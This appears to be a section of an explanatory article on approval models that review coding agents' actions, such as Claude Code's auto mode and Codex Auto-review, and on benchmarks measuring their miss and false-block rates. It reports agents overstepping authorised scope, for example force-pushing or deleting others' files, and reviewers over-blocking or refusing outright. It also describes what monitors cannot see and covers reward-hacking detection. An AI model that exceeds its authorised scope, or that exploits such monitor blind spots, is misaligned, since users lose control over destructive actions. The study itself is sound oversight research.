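Competition makes the restriction hard to maintain. Christiano and colleagues expect that if plans too complex for people to follow turn out to be very effective, someone will have a strong incentive to deploy systems that use them, even at significant risk. Developers would also need to know which actions people can evaluate. Asking the overseer isn't a reliable test, because overseers can wrongly believe they understand an action, as the one who approved the clean-up script did.

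## Approval models in coding agents

Developers of coding agents already apply a version of this restriction. Their agents run a limited set of actions without review, and an approval model reviews the rest. Anthropic's system, auto mode, became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026. OpenAI has offered a similar system, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex since April.

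### What each reviewer sees

According to Anthropic, auto mode runs read-only tools, such as file reads and searches, without review. It also allows edits to files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control. A classifier, which is a language model with written rules about what to block, reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file changes outside the project.

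The classifier first runs a quick filter, which is instructed to block when in doubt and outputs a single word. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage processes the same input with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.

Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and normally cuts off the network. Actions the sandbox permits run without review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that Codex must request approval for anything else, and that a separate Codex agent decides whether to grant it. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer can run read-only checks to find missing information, but it rarely does.

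| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | read-only tools, edits inside the project | anything the sandbox permits |
| Reviewer sees | user's messages, agent's actions | user's messages, agent's visible messages, actions and their results |
| Reviewer doesn't see | agent's own messages, results of its actions | agent's hidden reasoning |
| After a block | agent looks for a safer route or asks the user | agent looks for a safer route or asks the user |
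| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews of one turn |

Anthropic withholds the agent's messages so that the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It withholds the results of actions because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. In its tests, including both the messages and the results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which are meant to help but go beyond what the user would approve. A version given only the actions missed the fewest overeager actions, but it also blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

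If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the omission prevents the classifier from telling whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

### What triggers a question

Neither company describes a way to measure how novel an action is or whether the reviewer is competent to judge it. Both reviewers ultimately allow or block every action, so neither has an output that corresponds to ⊥. A block works as a safe default, and the agent then decides whether to ask the user.

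The system returns control to the user only when the number of blocked actions reaches a limit. Claude Code then goes back to manual approval, or ends the run if no user is present, and Codex interrupts the turn. This seldom happens in ordinary work. At Anthropic's reported false-alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode would review an average of about 5,000 harmless actions before reaching 20 blocks.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

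These limits count blocks, so they don't protect against confidently wrong approvals. If the reviewer approves deleting the data file that has no backup, the count doesn't rise and the user isn't asked.

Disagreement between auto mode's two stages is one possible sign of doubt. On 52 real overeager actions, the quick filter alone missed 6.6%, while the full classifier missed 17%. The reasoning stage therefore allowed about a tenth of these actions after the filter had stopped them, but it also cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%.

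If the system asked the user whenever the stages disagreed, and the user always answered correctly, the miss rate would return to 6.6%. But the user would also get about 81 questions per thousand harmless actions, reaching fifty questions after about 600 actions. By the time a session reached fifty questions, Anthropic's testers were approving nearly every dangerous command.

### What the companies measured

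The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The 52 overeager actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the miss rate is uncertain. If the classifier missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

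Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because the cases differ and OpenAI's are synthetic.

They also report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that it seldom blocks requests users would approve, but it is no evidence of safety. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%, and some of the users may have approved requests without reading them.

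### Tired reviewers and careful ones

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that it does better than people do in practice. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier's rate also stayed flat as sessions got longer. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so adding people like them as a second check would catch about 5% of its misses.

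Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or how careful they were.

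Neither comparison shows how auto mode would fare against a careful reviewer. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Many users don't check actions this carefully, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

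An approval model that abstained would need a person who is asked rarely and answers well, and the testers' behavior is weak evidence of how that person would answer. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue can't fully explain these approvals. Expecting every prompt to be harmless may have mattered as much.

The kind of question may also affect the quality of the labels. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans presented for approval. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants a different design, but the higher rate does suggest that people read plans. Asking fewer questions, about the task instead of a single command, might therefore produce better labels, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

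### When a related request passes for consent

Anthropic examined the overeager actions that its classifier missed. In most of them, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

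A novelty detector would probably miss these errors, because both the request and the command are common. The conversation log fits two rules, one in which cleaning up includes rewriting history and one in which it doesn't. A KWIK learner would ask about a case like this, but only if it considered both rules.

Agents themselves seldom ask in such cases. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 2,208 versions of 69 software-operations tasks, varying how clearly each request stated the action, its target and how far the damage could spread. They ran five combinations of agent and model with confirmations switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Vague targets caused most of the wrong choices, and hints that the system was shared or in production made agents barely less likely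 to act.

A separate benchmark tests whether auto mode catches such guesses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope, target or level of risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because 36.8% of all state-changing actions never reached the classifier. The agent made those changes by editing files inside the project. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

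These rates are far worse than Anthropic's 17%, but they don't contradict it, because the benchmark contains only ambiguous requests, while Anthropic collected its cases from ordinary work.

### Stating the rule

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the reviewers judged badly or lacked the rule they needed. They ran the same 128 tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code and recorded 143 actions outside the scope that the benchmark permitted. They then had the reviewers judge those actions again under different conditions.

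In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposes deleting another person's files, and the reviewer approves.

During the original runs, the reviewers missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They were not significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier actions.

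Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request. It stated which environment, owner and software component the agent could affect, but did not list the permitted objects. The reviewers judged the same actions with and without the added sentence.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
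| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the 54% in the original runs because the reviewer doesn't always repeat its decisions. In three rounds on the same 24 actions, with the same requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

Stronger reviewers did not help, because a more capable model still can't recover a rule that nobody has written down. With a more capable model from the same company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused to respond to any of the 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On 224 permitted actions from another set of tasks, its false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

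Facts about the targets didn't help by themselves either. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the actions using the same procedure. The models missed 58% with the basic information, 62% when they also saw the results of earlier actions, and 59% when they saw each target's owner and status as well.

The same facts became useful once the request stated the rule. Misses fell to 9% with the rule alone, 2% with the results of earlier actions and 1% with the targets' attributes. The effect was largest for cancelling jobs, where the command contains only a number. With the rule alone, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations, but only 4% once they could see the results linking each number to an owner.

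Some errors remained even when a reviewer correctly identified an action as unauthorized. Codex's reviewer rates both authorization and risk. With the rule stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated low on authorization and medium on risk, usually because it classed the damage as small or reversible.

The agents benefited too. In 384 new runs with the rules stated, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action.

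This is strong evidence that missing rules caused most of the errors on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence about what users could achieve, because Yang and colleagues derived the rules from the answer key, so every rule was complete and correct. A user would have to think of the rule first, just as the designer of a KWIK learner has to think of the right hypothesis. But eight statements covered all 128 tasks, so a few well-chosen questions might supply most of what a reviewer needs. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often a system would have to ask.

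### Observing what a command does

Sometimes the approval model lacks a fact about the command rather than about the user's wishes. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary build files, but a project's settings can cause it to delete the source code.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated container without network access before anyone approves it. Caper records which files changed and what the command tried to read or send, then gives a language model a short report. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

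The test used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table shows how the same approver performed when given different information.

| Information | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
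| Whole conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Whole conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the approver could reduce harm only by blocking more than half of the harmless commands. Predicting the effects made it more cautious about dangerous commands but no better at recognizing safe ones. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code cut harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9% and the share of twins blocked from 3.9% to 2.0%.

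A better uncertainty estimate could not have done this. At best, it would have marked both the dangerous command and its twin as undetermined, and the system would have asked the user about all 204. A user who hadn't read the tool's code couldn't have answered.

Caper can't undo effects outside the container, and a tool could detect the test environment and cause damage later. A weaker model also gained less from the evidence that observation provides, which cut the share of safe twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9% but raised harm from 25.5% to 33.3%.

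Anthropic's auto mode classifier now also gets information on whether the user has unsaved changes before a command that could discard them, and whether a code upload is going to a public or private destination. Its miss rate in outside adversarial tests fell from 12% to 7% after updates that mainly added this kind of context.

Written policies need similar detail. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested small, fast reviewers on 2,643 synthetic actions, using rules such as "permanently deletes data". With one-sentence rules, a model called Jev caught 89.3% of the hazards but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. When each rule included examples of what it does and doesn't cover, Jev caught 98.2% of the hazards and interrupted 4.8% of harmless actions. Several strong models did just as well when the examples used generic descriptions instead of specific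 commands, so the examples probably helped by clarifying the rules' boundaries.

Beno's company sells an approval product. The test also lacks the human judgements that matter, because language models wrote the labels from a rulebook that also informed the examples. But the improvement largely carried over to 16 new scenarios, where the rate at which Jev interrupted harmless actions fell from 25.0% to 6.7%.

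### Errors that remain when the facts are there

Supplying the facts doesn't guarantee a correct decision. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests that differed only in who had permission or who had written an instruction. The models had to carry out one request in each pair and refuse the other. They got both right in 5.8% of pairs without the information about permission and in 49% with it. A perfect check that blocked every unauthorized action would raise the figure to only 63%, because the models failed to carry out 37% of the authorized requests. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the data were sensitive.

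Adding a second reviewer can cause more authorized requests to be rejected. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested this on 1,215 access requests with known answers. One model wrongly approved a single request. Requiring a second model to agree prevented that error but led to the rejection of 171 more authorized requests.

The researchers also found that a block doesn't always reflect the model's judgement. In one run, a small model blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but it blocked 58 of them only because the software couldn't read its answer. It allowed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the researchers forced its answers into a readable format, it still blocked every forbidden operation and allowed 71 of the permitted ones. An evaluation that counted only blocked forbidden operations would have given the model a perfect score both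 times.

These experiments suggest that supplying missing facts is the better first step, although their designers deliberately built the tests around missing facts. The system still needs uncertainty estimates to recognize when to ask about facts that only the user knows, and those estimates would have to stay reliable on unfamiliar kinds of action.

### Confidence on unfamiliar sources

Reward hacking is hard to detect. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 responses from six of those datasets. The best model had an AUROC of 0.962. But of the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two containing long sessions with tools, which most resemble a coding agent's work. Tool use may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ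 in length, labelling and type of task.

Quan and colleagues then trained a small model on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, with improvements on five of the six datasets. But the model's probabilities got much worse. Log-loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, rose from 0.550 to 1.373.

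On datasets it hadn't seen, the trained detector ranked responses better than before, but its log-loss was higher than the 0.693 it would have had by always answering 50%. The log-loss rose because the detector made errors with great confidence. A system that asked a person only when the detector was unsure would have missed those errors.
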